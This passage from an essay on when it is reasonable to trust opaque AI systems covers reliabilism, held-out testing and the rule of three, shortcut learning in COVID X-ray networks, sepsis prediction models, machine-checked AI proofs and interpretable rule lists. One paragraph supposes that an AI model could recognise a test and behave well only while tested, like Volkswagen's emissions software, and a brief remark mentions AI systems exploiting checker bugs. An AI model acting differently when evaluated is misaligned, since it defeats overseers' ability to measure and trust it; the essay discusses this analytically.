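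The owner of the alien device learns the same evening whether a recipe was good. A doctor who uses a network to predict whether a cancer will return may wait years to learn whether the prediction was right, and if she treats the patient because of it, she may never know. Her own experience therefore gives her much weaker evidence than the owner gets from cooking, and she has to depend on other people's studies.

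Robertson (2025), in *AI, Trust and Reliability*, defends Baron and argues that the case for trusting unexplainable systems is stronger than Fan thinks. Baron's claim applies only where past performance is a sound basis for predicting future performance. A critic can accept this claim and still doubt that a particular hospital's network meets that condition.

Medicine has long accepted treatments without knowing how they work. The philosopher Alex John London compared such treatments to black-box AI in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019). Doctors prescribed aspirin for most of a century before anyone understood how it relieves pain, and researchers are still uncertain why lithium stabilises mood. Evidence that patients got better justified prescribing both drugs. Durán and Pozzi describe the demanding standard of evidence for new drugs today, which involves clinical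 trials, scientific debate, and independent testing for regulators in the United States and Europe.

The comparison is good evidence against the first premise, but drugs and networks differ in important ways. Every aspirin tablet contains the same chemical, whereas a network computes a new answer from each patient's data, and a small change in the data can alter the answer completely. Regulators also approve a drug for a stated use and dose, but a network may have no equivalent label.

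Sometimes nobody needs to rely on the system. BenevolentAI, a system that searches biomedical data and literature, identified the arthritis drug baricitinib as a possible treatment for COVID-19. Other researchers warned that the drug could increase herpes infections in some patients, and the team agreed to be cautious about recommending it for those patients. Durán and Pozzi treat this debate as part of what justified the system's output. It seems at least as natural to think that the output was a suggestion, and that using the drug had to be justified by evidence about the drug itself. Peters (2024), in *Science Based on Artificial Intelligence Need not Pose a Social Epistemological Problem*, points out that scientists rarely care where a hypothesis came from as long as they can test it.

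The first premise is therefore too strong. A person can have good reasons to believe an answer without access to the reasons that produced it. But most people who use a network have not tested it themselves and depend on someone else's word that it works.

### Who can answer for a network?

In *Of Opaque Oracles*, Ortmann (2025) argues that this kind of dependence is not new. The main example is AlphaFold2, a neural network from Google DeepMind that predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its chemical sequence. Nobody understands everything the network learned in training. Ortmann argues that biologists can still rely on it if trustworthy researchers have convincingly established its reliability for the task at hand. Biologists then need to trust those researchers, but not AlphaFold2 itself.

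This is a strong counterexample to the claim that someone must understand a network before scientists can rely on it. But it is a favourable case, because a laboratory can measure a protein's shape and nobody's values affect the result. When a network sorts people into healthy and unhealthy, evaluators must decide what counts as a right answer before they can measure its accuracy.

Peters raises a different objection, that Koskinen asks too much of a responsible agent. On her account, taking responsibility for a system requires fully understanding how it works inside. Peters thinks it is enough to be able to design, monitor and control the system so that it follows accepted procedures and is reliable. Parents are usually liable for the damage their three-year-old causes, even though they often do not understand why he does things and his brain is more complicated than any existing network.

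The example supports Peters only up to a point. Parents who pay for a broken window accept responsibility for what their son did, but they don't vouch for the truth of what he says. Koskinen made a similar distinction in her 2024 reply. She agreed that developers are morally and sometimes legally responsible for opaque systems, but said that science needs "informed epistemic responsibility". This means someone must be able to describe the basis of a classification on request and explain the criteria used in individual cases.

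In a second reply, *Living with Uncertainty*, Peters answers that developers have this kind of responsibility too, because they choose the training data, test the model, look for features that should not affect its output, and retrain it. They remain uncertain about what the model is doing, but no empirical scientist is certain of a conclusion. Peters suggests that trust and responsibility come in degrees, so research with an opaque network may deserve somewhat less trust than research without one, but still deserve enough. Peters also worries that Koskinen's view would let developers excuse careless work by saying that nobody understands the system.

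The second premise also denies that a network gives reasons anyone can check. Engineers have developed separate methods that produce post-hoc explanations of a network's outputs, and these might supply such reasons. Durán and Pozzi object that these methods lead to a regress. If a simpler model explains the network, we need a reason to think its explanation is accurate. A further model could explain the simpler one, but we would then need a reason to believe that model too. The regress ends only if we reach something people can check for themselves, or if we take what Durán and Pozzi call "a leap of faith" and accept one of the explanations as reliable.

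A direct test could stop the regress much earlier. To check an explanation that a network relied on one part of an image, an engineer can cover that part and see whether the output changes. Peters lists several such tests. Explanations may do poorly on them, but none requires a second explanation to check the first. Computational reliabilism also faces a regress, because each source of evidence for reliability needs support from another. Both approaches have to stop somewhere, so it would be unfair to count the regress against explanations alone.

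Both premises therefore need qualification. A doctor is not relying on a network blindly if she has read a good evaluation of it, has reason to believe the evaluators, and would change her practice if later results were bad. Like Erin in Buchak's example, she doesn't have faith in it either. The argument is much stronger against a doctor who uses a network because the hospital bought it, without knowing whether anyone tested it.

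### Are people any easier to check?

Another reply is that people are opaque too. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers chose the best of four pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. The pairs were identical, but shoppers chose the one on the far right more than three times as often as the one on the far left. None mentioned position when giving their reasons, and when the experimenters asked about it, almost all denied that it had affected them. Their explanations were plausible and probably sincere, but had low fidelity to how they had actually chosen.

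Peters uses this kind of opacity to argue against Koskinen. If people can take responsibility for an output only when they understand everything that led to it, then nobody can take responsibility for a scientist's conclusions, including the scientist. That would make all science untrustworthy, which is absurd. The philosopher Thomas Mitchell (2025) also argues that opacity should not entirely prevent us from trusting AI, though there may be other reasons for caution. A post on the blog Crooked Timber (2026) adds a precedent from physics. Physicists used some Monte Carlo simulations, which estimate a result from many random trials, even though nobody could follow them in practice.

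These replies show that a hidden process does not by itself make reliance unjustified, but they do not establish that a network is in the same position as a colleague, because people have other ways of earning trust.

A colleague can usually offer grounds that others can examine. Peters imagines a neuroradiologist who diagnoses Alzheimer's disease from a brain scan. She points to the plaques in one region, describes her training, and cites her record of accurate diagnoses. If the patient's age influenced her more than the plaques did, her explanation would have low fidelity, but another radiologist could still check whether the plaques support the diagnosis. *Justifiability and AI* applies to such cases a distinction from the philosophy of action between motivating reasons, which led someone to a decision, and normative reasons, which count in favour of it. Koskinen answers the comparison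 with people by arguing that science depends on public justifications, which other scientists can examine whatever went on in the author's head.

Peters replies that an explanation method could also highlight the plaques, which would give the doctors the same grounds to examine. This seems right when a network responds to something doctors already understand. Vedaldi's hypothetical mammogram network, however, responds to features of tissue that medicine has never identified. Highlighting the tissue would show a radiologist where to look, but she would have no independent way of telling whether what she saw was a sign of cancer.

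People also know a lot about the mistakes other people make, partly from being people themselves. An examiner can pass a learner driver after less than an hour on the road, because someone who stops for a pedestrian in a red coat will almost certainly stop for one in a blue coat. A short test reveals much less about a network, because the same assumption is risky there. *Generative AI is untrustworthy* (Pritchard, 2026) discusses pairs of images that look identical to people but differ slightly in their pixels. A system may describe one accurately and get the other completely wrong.

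Accountability gives people a further reason to be careful. A radiologist knows she can lose her licence if she keeps making mistakes. A network has no career to protect, though its developers do. The threat of punishment can make them test the network more thoroughly without making it more careful about any particular answer.

We can also go back to a person and ask again. Warwick Business School's *How can you trust AI* argues that people trust one another because other people can justify themselves, respond to criticism and stay consistent, not because they understand each other's neurons. AI systems that did something similar might earn trust in the same way. An image classifier can't do this, since it usually returns the same number when asked again. A chatbot can reply, but Pritchard observes that chatbots usually withdraw a false statement as soon as a user challenges it. Asking again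 gives useful evidence only if a chatbot stands by true answers more often than false ones, so one that withdraws every answer when challenged provides no such evidence.

### What a good record leaves open

Even when a network has been well tested, a doctor must still judge how well its record applies to a particular patient. Suppose a network was right about 950 of 1,000 test patients, or 95 percent. Of these patients, 900 had a common form of a disease, and the network was right about 873 of them, or 97 percent. The other 100 had a rare form, and it was right about only 77 of them, so the 95 percent figure is misleading for a patient with the rare form. If the patient is also over 80, the test may have included only three or four similar patients, too few to give a useful figure.

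Every case belongs to many classes, and a process can be reliable for some of them and unreliable for others. Epistemologists call this the generality problem. Opacity makes it worse because testers have to guess which groups need separate testing, whereas someone who can read a rule can see which differences between patients affect its output. ALVINN's good average on highway images hid its poor performance on those with guardrails until Pomerleau thought to measure them separately.

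Durán's example is Watson for Oncology, an IBM system that recommended cancer treatments. It reportedly worked well in the United States, though Durán notes that critics thought IBM had exaggerated its achievements. In South Korea and Denmark, only a fraction of its recommendations matched or nearly matched the judgement of local doctors. This shows that doctors cannot assume a system's record in one country applies in another. It doesn't prove that the system was wrong, since hospitals in different countries may reasonably prefer different treatments.

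A second difficulty remains even if the doctor has the right figure. Durán and Pozzi imagine a generally reliable system that wrongly tells one cancer patient she is healthy. The system still counts as reliable, but that doesn't help her, and it is unclear whether her doctors may keep relying on it as before. Some philosophers argue that a reliable but opaque system cannot give a doctor knowledge even when it is right. *The Epistemic Cost of Opacity* considers a doctor who uses such a system to predict whether a patient's breast cancer will return. The system might be malfunctioning, the doctor has no way to check its output, and the stakes are high. The paper concludes that if the doctor's belief is true, it is true partly by luck and does not count as knowledge.

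Pritchard makes a similar argument about generative AI. A belief is *safe* if it could not easily have been false. Someone who reasons from the odds that her lottery ticket has lost is almost certainly right, but she doesn't know that it has lost, because she would have been wrong if a few balls had fallen differently. She would know if she read the result in a good newspaper. Pritchard thinks generative AI is more like the lottery reasoning, since it is usually right but can easily produce a false answer in surprising ways. A person therefore gains no knowledge by relying on its output alone, although she can by checking it.

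Pritchard's claim that relying on something is appropriate only when the outcome is safe is harder to accept. The example is a parachute that opens 99 percent of the time but has a design flaw that makes it nearly fail on every jump. Few people would use it, but the one percent chance of death is enough to explain why. Suppose another parachute opens smoothly 99 percent of the time and otherwise fails completely, with no way to predict when. It is hard to see why anyone should prefer one to the other, and someone in a burning plane should use whichever is nearer. Similarly, a doctor choosing a treatment often does not know whether the cancer will return, but she can still be justified in acting on a well-supported estimate of the risk.

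Value judgements hidden in a model are a separate problem. Suppose two networks each make 50 mistakes in 1,000 scans. One misses 40 cancers and raises 10 false alarms, while the other misses 10 cancers and raises 40 false alarms. They are equally accurate, but a hospital that chooses between them is deciding how many unnecessary biopsies to accept for each cancer found early. Testers can find this difference by counting missed cancers and false alarms separately, so addressing Koskinen's worry about values does not always require seeing inside the network.

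Counting a network's errors does not help when people disagree about what it should measure. Durán's example is the concept of health. A programmer may define health by normal biological measurements, and the system will then apply that definition to everyone. A community that considers blood transfusions harmful may regard a member who has had one as unhealthy, even if her measurements are normal. If the system classifies her as healthy, a test that uses the programmer's definition will not count this as an error.

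Accuracy is also the wrong standard for some decisions. Durán and Pozzi return to the network that classified faces as criminal and imagine a judge who sends someone to prison because of the curve of their nose. Such a sentence would violate the defendant's right to due process, and a more accurate network would not make it fairer.

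## What can be checked when the reasons cannot?

Where accuracy is the right standard, a person who cannot follow a network's reasoning may still be able to check its track record and, for some questions, the answer itself. A track record is how often the network has been right on cases whose answer is known. It is evidence of how accurate the network's answers are in general, and that evidence weakens as new cases become less like the old ones. A direct check can settle whether a particular answer is right, but many of the questions people ask networks don't allow one.

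### How much does a clean record show?

Engineers set some cases aside before training and score the network only on these held-out cases. Its score on the training cases is poor evidence of how it will perform on new ones, because a large network can fit the training cases almost perfectly without learning anything that holds for others. If the held-out cases resemble those the network will be used on, its score on them is a fair estimate of how well it will perform.

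Suppose a network makes no mistakes at all on its held-out cases. If it fails on each case with probability p, and the cases are independent, the chance of n cases without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. A tester can ask which failure rate would make such a clean run just 5 percent likely:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is approximately −p, so p ≈ 3/n, which is called the rule of three. After n independent cases without a failure, a tester can say with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n. At that confidence level, showing that the rate is below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 cases without a failure, and showing that it is below 1 in a million takes about 3 million. A single failure among the n cases raises the bound to about 4.7/n.

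The 95 percent describes the method, not the network. If a hospital tested 100 networks that all failed slightly more often than 1 in 1,000, about five of them would get through 3,000 cases without an error. The bound also has to be calculated separately for each kind of patient. With only 30 cases of a rare form of the disease, all without an error, the failure rate for that form could be almost 1 in 10.

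Ruling out rare but serious failures therefore takes a great deal of testing. In *Driving to Safety*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculated how much self-driving cars would need. In 2013, crashes in the United States killed 1.09 people for every 100 million miles driven. To show with 95 percent confidence that self-driving cars do no worse, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars averaging 25 miles an hour, day and night, would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. By 2015 Google's test fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles without a fatal crash. By the rule of three, that record was compatible with a death rate more than 200 times the human one.

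These figures assume that no deaths occur. Kalra and Paddock calculate that if some do, a company would have to observe about 96 of them to estimate the rate to within 20 percent. At the human rate, this would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet. A safer system would take even longer to measure because deaths would be rarer. Injuries are much easier to study because they are about 70 times as common as deaths, and a few million injury-free miles would be enough.

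Kalra and Paddock's method ignores everything about a car except its mileage. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a 2025 exchange on a mailing list for safety engineers, one contributor objects that engineers always take many precautions before building a car, and that the better question is how much the driving adds to the confidence they already had. Suppose they are 90 percent sure that a car's death rate is 1 per 100 million miles, and think there is a 10 percent chance that it is 10 per 100 million. The chance of driving 10 million miles without a death is about 90 percent for the safer car and 37 percent for the more dangerous one. If the car does so, their confidence that it is the safer one should rise from 90 to about 96 percent, even though 10 million miles is far less than the 275 million Kalra and Paddock's method requires.

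This is a more realistic way to reason, but the conclusion now depends heavily on the initial 90 percent confidence. For brakes or an airbag, that confidence comes largely from knowing how the part works. Engineers know much less about how a learned model works, so they have less basis for initial confidence and need more evidence from the model's record.

### When the test differs from the job

The rule of three also assumes that future cases will be like the tested ones. *In Code We Trust?* (Bau, 2017) gives two reasons to doubt how much testing can establish. The first is that a system with only 1,000 yes-or-no inputs has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible combinations of values, far more than anyone could try. But a random sample of patients can still bound a network's failure rate, however many patients are possible. A pollster can likewise estimate how a country will vote from a few thousand people, and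 the country's size hardly matters as long as the sample is random.

Bau's second reason is stronger. A sample describes the future only if the world stays the same, and people keep changing it, sometimes on purpose to beat the system. Bau concludes that we should not trust code unless someone can understand rules that govern its behaviour. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow takes the opposite view in *Our Days Are Numbered* (2025), a post on the blog Computational Complexity. He asks whether people board planes because they understand the physics or because flying has a good safety record. Passengers do rely on the record, but they can do so partly because engineers understand planes well enough to notice when a design change makes the old record irrelevant. A learned model's record can become irrelevant just because the model is used in a different hospital.

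In the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic, several teams reported networks that could detect the disease in chest X-rays with high accuracy. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) trained networks the same way to find out what such networks learn. The 408 X-rays of infected patients came from scientific articles and websites. The uninfected ones came from a collection of 112,120 images from a single American hospital. A network that could tell the two sources apart, for example by the style of lettering, could therefore predict the diagnosis perfectly.

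The networks did well on held-out images, which came from the same two sources and contained the same clues. On X-rays from hospitals around Valencia in Spain, they lost half their predictive performance. Radiographers put a small marker on each X-ray to distinguish left from right, and the markers looked different in the two sources. To find the cause of the drop, DeGrave and colleagues swapped the markers between an infected and an uninfected patient's images, and the networks' outputs shifted towards the diagnosis that went with the new marker. Swapping random patches of the same size had a significantly smaller effect. Moving the collarbones to the top edge of the image also raised the predicted odds of COVID-19, because patients in the two sources had been in different positions.

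Testing on the Spanish X-rays exposed the failure without anyone looking inside the networks, which favours testing. But DeGrave and colleagues also found that some irrelevant clues work in more than one place. For example, the networks could pick up how a patient was positioned, and this clue carried over to the Spanish images. A network that relies on such a clue can pass a test at a new hospital and fail at the next one. The researchers estimated that only a minority of their networks' performance came from real signs of the disease. The markers would have been hard to suspect from the scores alone. Once the researchers suspected them, though, they could swap them in an ordinary experiment, whose result did not depend on trusting any explanation of the network.

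Hospitals have learned a similar lesson from a model that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The medical records company Epic released it in 2018, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. When Andrew Wong and colleagues tested it on Michigan patients in 2021, it did much worse than earlier reports had suggested. According to *Physiological Data Integration and Predictive Modeling in Intensive Care*, it caught 33 percent of sepsis cases, and only 12 percent of its alerts were right. Its separation score, the measure Wu and Zhang used for their face classifier, was 0.63, meaning that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis had a 63 percent chance of scoring higher than one without it. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that the model's scores in outside tests ranged from 0.47, which is worse than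 guessing, to 0.83.

The first Epic model was a form of logistic regression, which is essentially a weighted sum, not a neural network. Commercial secrecy kept hospitals from reading it. One of its inputs was whether the patient was receiving antibiotics, which doctors often order because they already suspect an infection. Anyone who could read the list of inputs might have questioned that one before hospitals used the model.

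Epic's second version, released in 2022, has done better. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed 227,091 hospital visits in four American health systems. The new model's separation scores ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, against 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one on the same patients. Epic's own tests had given 0.83 to 0.86, so this time the company's figures held up. Each health system had first adjusted the model to its own patients, but the results still varied a good deal:

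| Health system | Separation score | Alert threshold that catches 60% of cases | Share of those alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, it would have missed more than 40 percent of its sepsis cases. MetroHealth had the best separation score, yet a larger share of its alerts were false than in Oregon, because sepsis was rarer among its patients. The share of correct alerts also depends on how they are judged. When Wong and colleagues checked whether sepsis followed each prediction within four hours, only 2 to 4 percent of alerts were correct. A hospital therefore can't learn much from an advertised score of 0.92 about how often its nurses will respond to false alarms.

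Other models also score lower in hospitals than in internal tests. *Transforming sepsis management* lists one, TREWS, that scored 0.97 in internal tests and 0.88 when five hospitals used it on about 590,000 patients. A score of 0.88 is still good, and these studies don't suggest that records are useless, but they do suggest that hospitals should measure a model on their own patients and keep measuring. As of August 2025, more than 100 organisations were still using Epic's first version.

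In all these cases the inputs changed after the test, but the way the system responded to them did not. A system that can recognise a test may also behave differently during one. Volkswagen's diesel cars did this without machine learning, using software that detected emissions tests and reduced pollution only while they lasted. A capable AI model could also detect that it is being tested, even if nobody intended it to. The rule of three then cannot limit the failure rate in ordinary use, however many cases the testers add, because every case comes from the situation in which the model behaves well. Testers can try to make tests indistinguishable from ordinary use, or monitor the model once it is in use.

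### Intellectual debt

A hospital that relies on a good record without knowing what produced it takes a risk that may not show up for years. Zittrain (2022), in *Intellectual Debt*, compares this to borrowing, and says people take on intellectual debt when they use an answer that works before they know why. The leaflet for the wakefulness drug modafinil, for example, states that its mechanism is unknown. Aspirin dates from 1897, and it took 98 years to explain how it works. Zittrain does not object to such borrowing in itself, and says that only a pedant would refuse a life-saving drug because nobody knew how it worked. The worry is that machine learning extends this practice to almost every field at once.

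Zittrain gives three reasons why the debt matters. One is that people who don't know why a system works can't predict how it will handle unusual inputs. The patch that made classifiers label images as a toaster is one example. Zittrain describes another, a model turtle made by MIT students that Google's image classifier misclassified as a rifle from every angle.

The second reason is that systems interact. In 2011 the biologist Michael Eisen noticed that the cheapest new copy of an ordinary book about flies cost more than $1.7 million on Amazon. Two sellers were using automatic pricing. Each day, one set its price to 0.9983 times the other's, and the other then set its price to 1.27059 times that. The prices therefore rose by about 27% a day, doubling roughly every three days. Each rule made sense by itself, and testing either one alone would not have revealed the problem. The same is true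 of learned models that use one another's outputs. Good records for ten individual models don't show how any of their 45 possible pairs will behave together.

The example fits Zittrain's point about interaction better than the point about missing explanations. Both pricing rules were simple enough for Eisen to work out from a few days of prices, and each seller presumably understood their own, but the sellers did not know about each other. Explaining each model separately would not fix this, though it would make the cause easier to find afterwards.

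The third reason concerns science. Companies own much of the data and may be satisfied with answers that have no theory behind them, and if funding follows answers, universities may stop looking for the theory too. Zittrain proposes a public "balance sheet" that records where society relies on unexplained answers. Companies whose systems are widely used would deposit their data and algorithms with academics, who could then decide which answers to explain first. Health predictions, for example, should come before pizza recipes. This would help where someone can find an explanation, but it is less clear what to do when the pattern a network has found is too complicated for anyone to state as a theory.

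### Answers that anyone can check

Some answers can be checked without knowing how reliable their source is. Most people would need some time to find two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,051. If someone suggests 83 and 97, a single multiplication shows that the answer is correct, whether it came from a mathematician, a neural network or a guess. Computer scientists call a piece of information that makes an answer easy to check a certificate.

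A standard example in computer science is the 3-SAT problem. It starts with a list of conditions on variables that can each be true or false. Every condition offers three alternatives, such as "A is true, or B is true, or C is false", and the task is to find values that satisfy the whole list. With 30 variables there are more than a billion possible combinations, and each further variable doubles the number. But checking a proposed solution only requires reading down the list.

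In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed that no method could do fundamentally better on 3-SAT than this kind of doubling. Their Exponential Time Hypothesis states that, for some constant c above zero, every method needs about 2^(cn) steps for n variables. Many other results in computer science depended on it. On 26 October 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its models had refuted the hypothesis. Lance Fortnow explains in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that the model found a method whose exponent grows like n × log log n / √(log n). Divided by n, this shrinks towards zero as n increases, so the exponent eventually falls below cn for every c above zero.

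Testing could not have established this, so the evidence has to be a proof. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the method tries every combination unless the problem has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, a number with more than 39,000 digits. On any problem that fits into a computer, the new method would therefore look no better than the old one.

OpenAI published its proof with a version in Lean, a programming language for mathematical statements and proofs. Leonardo de Moura developed the first version of Lean at Microsoft in 2013 to prove that software was correct, according to Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026). A proof in Lean breaks the argument into steps so small that each one follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule. Lean's core, a comparatively small program called the kernel, checks each step and rejects the proof if any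 step doesn't follow.

The kernel checks only the finished proof, not how anyone found it. Even if the model that wrote the proof were wrong 99 times out of 100, a proof that passed would be no weaker. Trust in the proof depends on the reliability of the checking, so it doesn't require a reliabilist defence of the model or a record like AlphaFold2's. Two days after the announcement, Fortnow wrote that he had not verified the proof himself but that it was "safe to assume" the hypothesis was false. The computer scientist Henry Yuen reacted similarly when an OpenAI model solved a problem he had left open in 2016. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, he presumes the proof is correct, partly because there is a Lean version, and expects to need some time to digest it.

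Some of these proofs are too long for anyone to read and understand. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's models to prove the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis, which extends an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. Aaronson (2026) reports in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that the proof is 17.4 million lines of Lean. Reading it at one line a second, without sleeping, would take more than 200 days. The proof is, for practical purposes, as opaque as the network that produced it, yet people have an excellent reason to believe the result.

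After a proof has been checked, mathematicians may still want to know why the theorem is true. A checked proof that nobody understands is a form of intellectual debt, though mathematicians sometimes find an explanation quickly. Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali posted simpler refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) within days. *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) discusses another, which had appeared by late November. Mathematicians could start work at once because they had the proof to study, whereas chemists had no such text for aspirin.

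### Does the proof match the question?

Anyone who relies on a machine-checked proof still has to rely on the checker. Lean has a good record, and readers on the Computational Complexity blog thought that bugs in it were very unlikely to matter unless somebody was trying to exploit them. One added that a swarm of AI systems might try. A programmer can also weaken the check by writing "sorry" in place of a missing step. Lean then accepts everything built on that step, with a warning. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* describes another shortcut, which hands part of the checking to a much larger program and so adds to the code that must be trusted. Both are easy to search for, and none of the ten main files in the release that noze examined used either.

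A more likely problem is that Lean has verified the wrong theorem. Bill Gasarch, Fortnow's co-author on the blog, makes this point in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* (2026). Suppose someone wants to prove a claim about all even numbers and accidentally defines an even number as one that is both even and odd. No such numbers exist, so the claim is trivially true, and Lean will accept a proof. The proof is correct, but it doesn't establish the intended claim. Only somebody who reads the definitions can find this kind of error.

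Szeider did this reading for the Exponential Time Hypothesis. OpenAI's Lean version proves a slightly weaker bound than its paper, which Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026) treats as a shortcoming. Szeider confirmed that the Lean statement correctly expresses the intended result and that its bound is still low enough to refute the hypothesis. The Lean proof therefore covers the refutation, and only the paper's exact bound depends on the printed argument.

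Anthropic published its own refutation on the same day. In the paper, which Novaknown quotes, Anthropic discloses that it left AI models to judge whether the Lean version matched the printed proof. Lean checked the proof, while copies of the model only compared the two versions, an important distinction that Novaknown's headline blurs. The comparison still matters. Copies of one model may miss the same errors, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among independent readers.

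In September 2026 OpenAI also proved that solutions of the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can "blow up", meaning that the fluid's speed becomes infinite. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) compares the printed proof with the Lean code and finds places where the code makes stronger assumptions. One example is Lemma 8.6, an intermediate result. A lemma with stronger assumptions covers fewer cases, so Lean has verified a weaker claim than the printed one.

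Such a mismatch does not undermine the final theorem as long as it is stated correctly in Lean, because Lean has checked a complete proof of it. But Lean has not certified the printed proof, which is the one people will read and learn from. *FaithSieve* (2026), which proposes a way of grading proofs, explains that software good at finding proofs may prove the result in its own way and skip over an error in the original argument.

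The part that people still have to read is usually much shorter than the proof, and an expert can inspect it. Nobody can survey all 17.4 million lines, but a mathematician who wants to rely on them only has to understand the final statement and the definitions it uses, because the kernel checks the rest.

### When the answer key is wrong

Many scientific questions have definite answers but no formal proof that a computer can check. For these, testers compare a network's answer with one that people have worked out. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished problems in theoretical physics from specialists. A leading expert could typically solve one in about a day or less. Formulas are hard to compare because the same one can be written in many ways, so the organisers supplied values for the quantities and asked for numbers that would be almost impossible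 to guess. For example, a question about how fast hypothetical particles called axions turn into light asks for two specific rates.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra answered 49 of the 50 problems correctly, at an average cost of under $3 per problem. The organisers had at first marked several more of its answers as wrong. When they went back to the physicists who had set those problems, the physicists found subtle mistakes in their own solutions. Once the solutions were corrected, Astra's answers to those problems were all right.

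A model's track record is reliable only if the answers used to grade it are correct. If the specialists had not rechecked their answers, their errors would have counted against the model and the published score would have been too low. Other tests have had the same problem. Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had experts re-grade leading physics tests for *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* and found that the tests were broken and that models had come close to the maximum score. Correcting the answer key only where the model disagrees with it can also introduce a bias, because if a physicist and a model make the same mistake, the model's answer counts as right and nobody has a reason to recheck it.

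Physicists could settle the disagreements by redoing the calculation, without knowing how Astra had reached its answer or which of the two parties was generally more reliable. Chandra and colleagues point out, however, that a well-defined calculation appears only late in research, after somebody has chosen a theory and a question worth asking; those choices can't be checked against a known answer.

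### Diagnoses and parole forecasts

In principle, a program can be proved correct even if nobody understands how it works. In *Complexity and Explainable AI* (2023), Fortnow recalls imagining a method so powerful that it could find the smallest possible circuit for a task, though nobody would know why the circuit worked. Ryan Williams replied that the same power could be used to find a proof that the circuit does what it should, and software could then check the proof. But someone first has to state exactly what the circuit should do. This is easy for a program that sorts a list, but nobody can write a formal definition that separates every scan that shows cancer from every scan that doesn't.

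A doctor can sometimes check a network's diagnosis with another test. If the network flags a lump, a biopsy will usually show whether it is cancer, and the network's reasons then matter much less. A biopsy costs money and carries some risk, so doctors do it only for some patients, often those the network has flagged. Cancers the network misses may therefore stay hidden until the patients become ill. No biopsy can check a forecast that a cancer will return, so the doctor must wait years for an outcome that treatment may obscure.

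A parole forecast is harder still to check. It comes with no certificate, so the board has to rely on the model's track record. Suppose a model gives a prisoner a 30 percent chance of committing another crime within two years. If the board releases him, what he does can't show whether the forecast was right, since a 30 percent chance allows for either outcome. To check the figure, the board needs results for a large group of people with the same score, and even then the figure describes the group. If the board keeps him in prison, it will never find out what he would have done outside, so the track record will contain mostly people whom the board already considered safe enough to release.

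## Can inspectable models replace opaque ones?

A parole board that cannot check a forecast could still check the rule behind it, if the rule were short enough to read. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that it usually could be, at least for structured data. These are tables in which each row is a case and each column records something meaningful, such as age or past arrests. Rudin says that neural networks are often no more accurate than far simpler models on well-prepared data of this kind. If she is right, an organisation that uses an opaque model for these decisions could often have used a simpler one without losing accuracy. Rudin also rejects post-hoc explanations as a substitute, because they can misdescribe the model.

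Rudin disputes many researchers' assumption that readable models must be less accurate. She criticises a chart of this trade-off from DARPA, the US military's research agency, because its axes have no units and it plots no data. On her own project to predict failures in New York City's power grid, competing algorithms differed in performance by at most 1 percent on a fixed set of data. Because the team could read the results, they found errors in the data and false assumptions about where the data came from, and correcting these improved the predictions significantly.

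### Three rules for predicting rearrest

Rudin's main example involves COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. COMPAS takes more than 130 inputs, and the company that owns it keeps the formula secret. Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, used an algorithm called CORELS to look for a short list of rules that could do the same job. On records from Broward County, Florida, it produced this list for predicting arrest within two years:

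1. If the person is 18 to 20 and male, predict arrest.
2. Otherwise, if the person is 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

On people outside the training data, CORELS rule lists were right 66.5 percent of the time on average, and COMPAS was right 66.0 percent of the time. Neither figure is impressive, since predicting that no one in these records would be arrested again would be right about 55 percent of the time.

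Anyone can apply the rules in their head and object to them. The list predicts arrest for a 19-year-old man with no record but not for a 19-year-old woman with three prior offences. A defence lawyer who finds this unfair can point to the first rule as the cause. Short lists also leave less room for clerical errors. Rudin notes that if clerks get 1 percent of entries wrong, more than half of all COMPAS forms will contain a mistake. With exactly 130 entries, the share is 1 − 0.99¹³⁰, or 73 percent. For a list that needs only age, sex and prior offences, it is 3 percent.

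The comparison with COMPAS is weak evidence about neural networks because COMPAS isn't one. Experts designed it, and the company keeps it secret, but Rudin thinks, judging by its documentation, that people could read it if it were published. It is more relevant that Angelino and colleagues found their rule lists as accurate as random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees and are too big to read.

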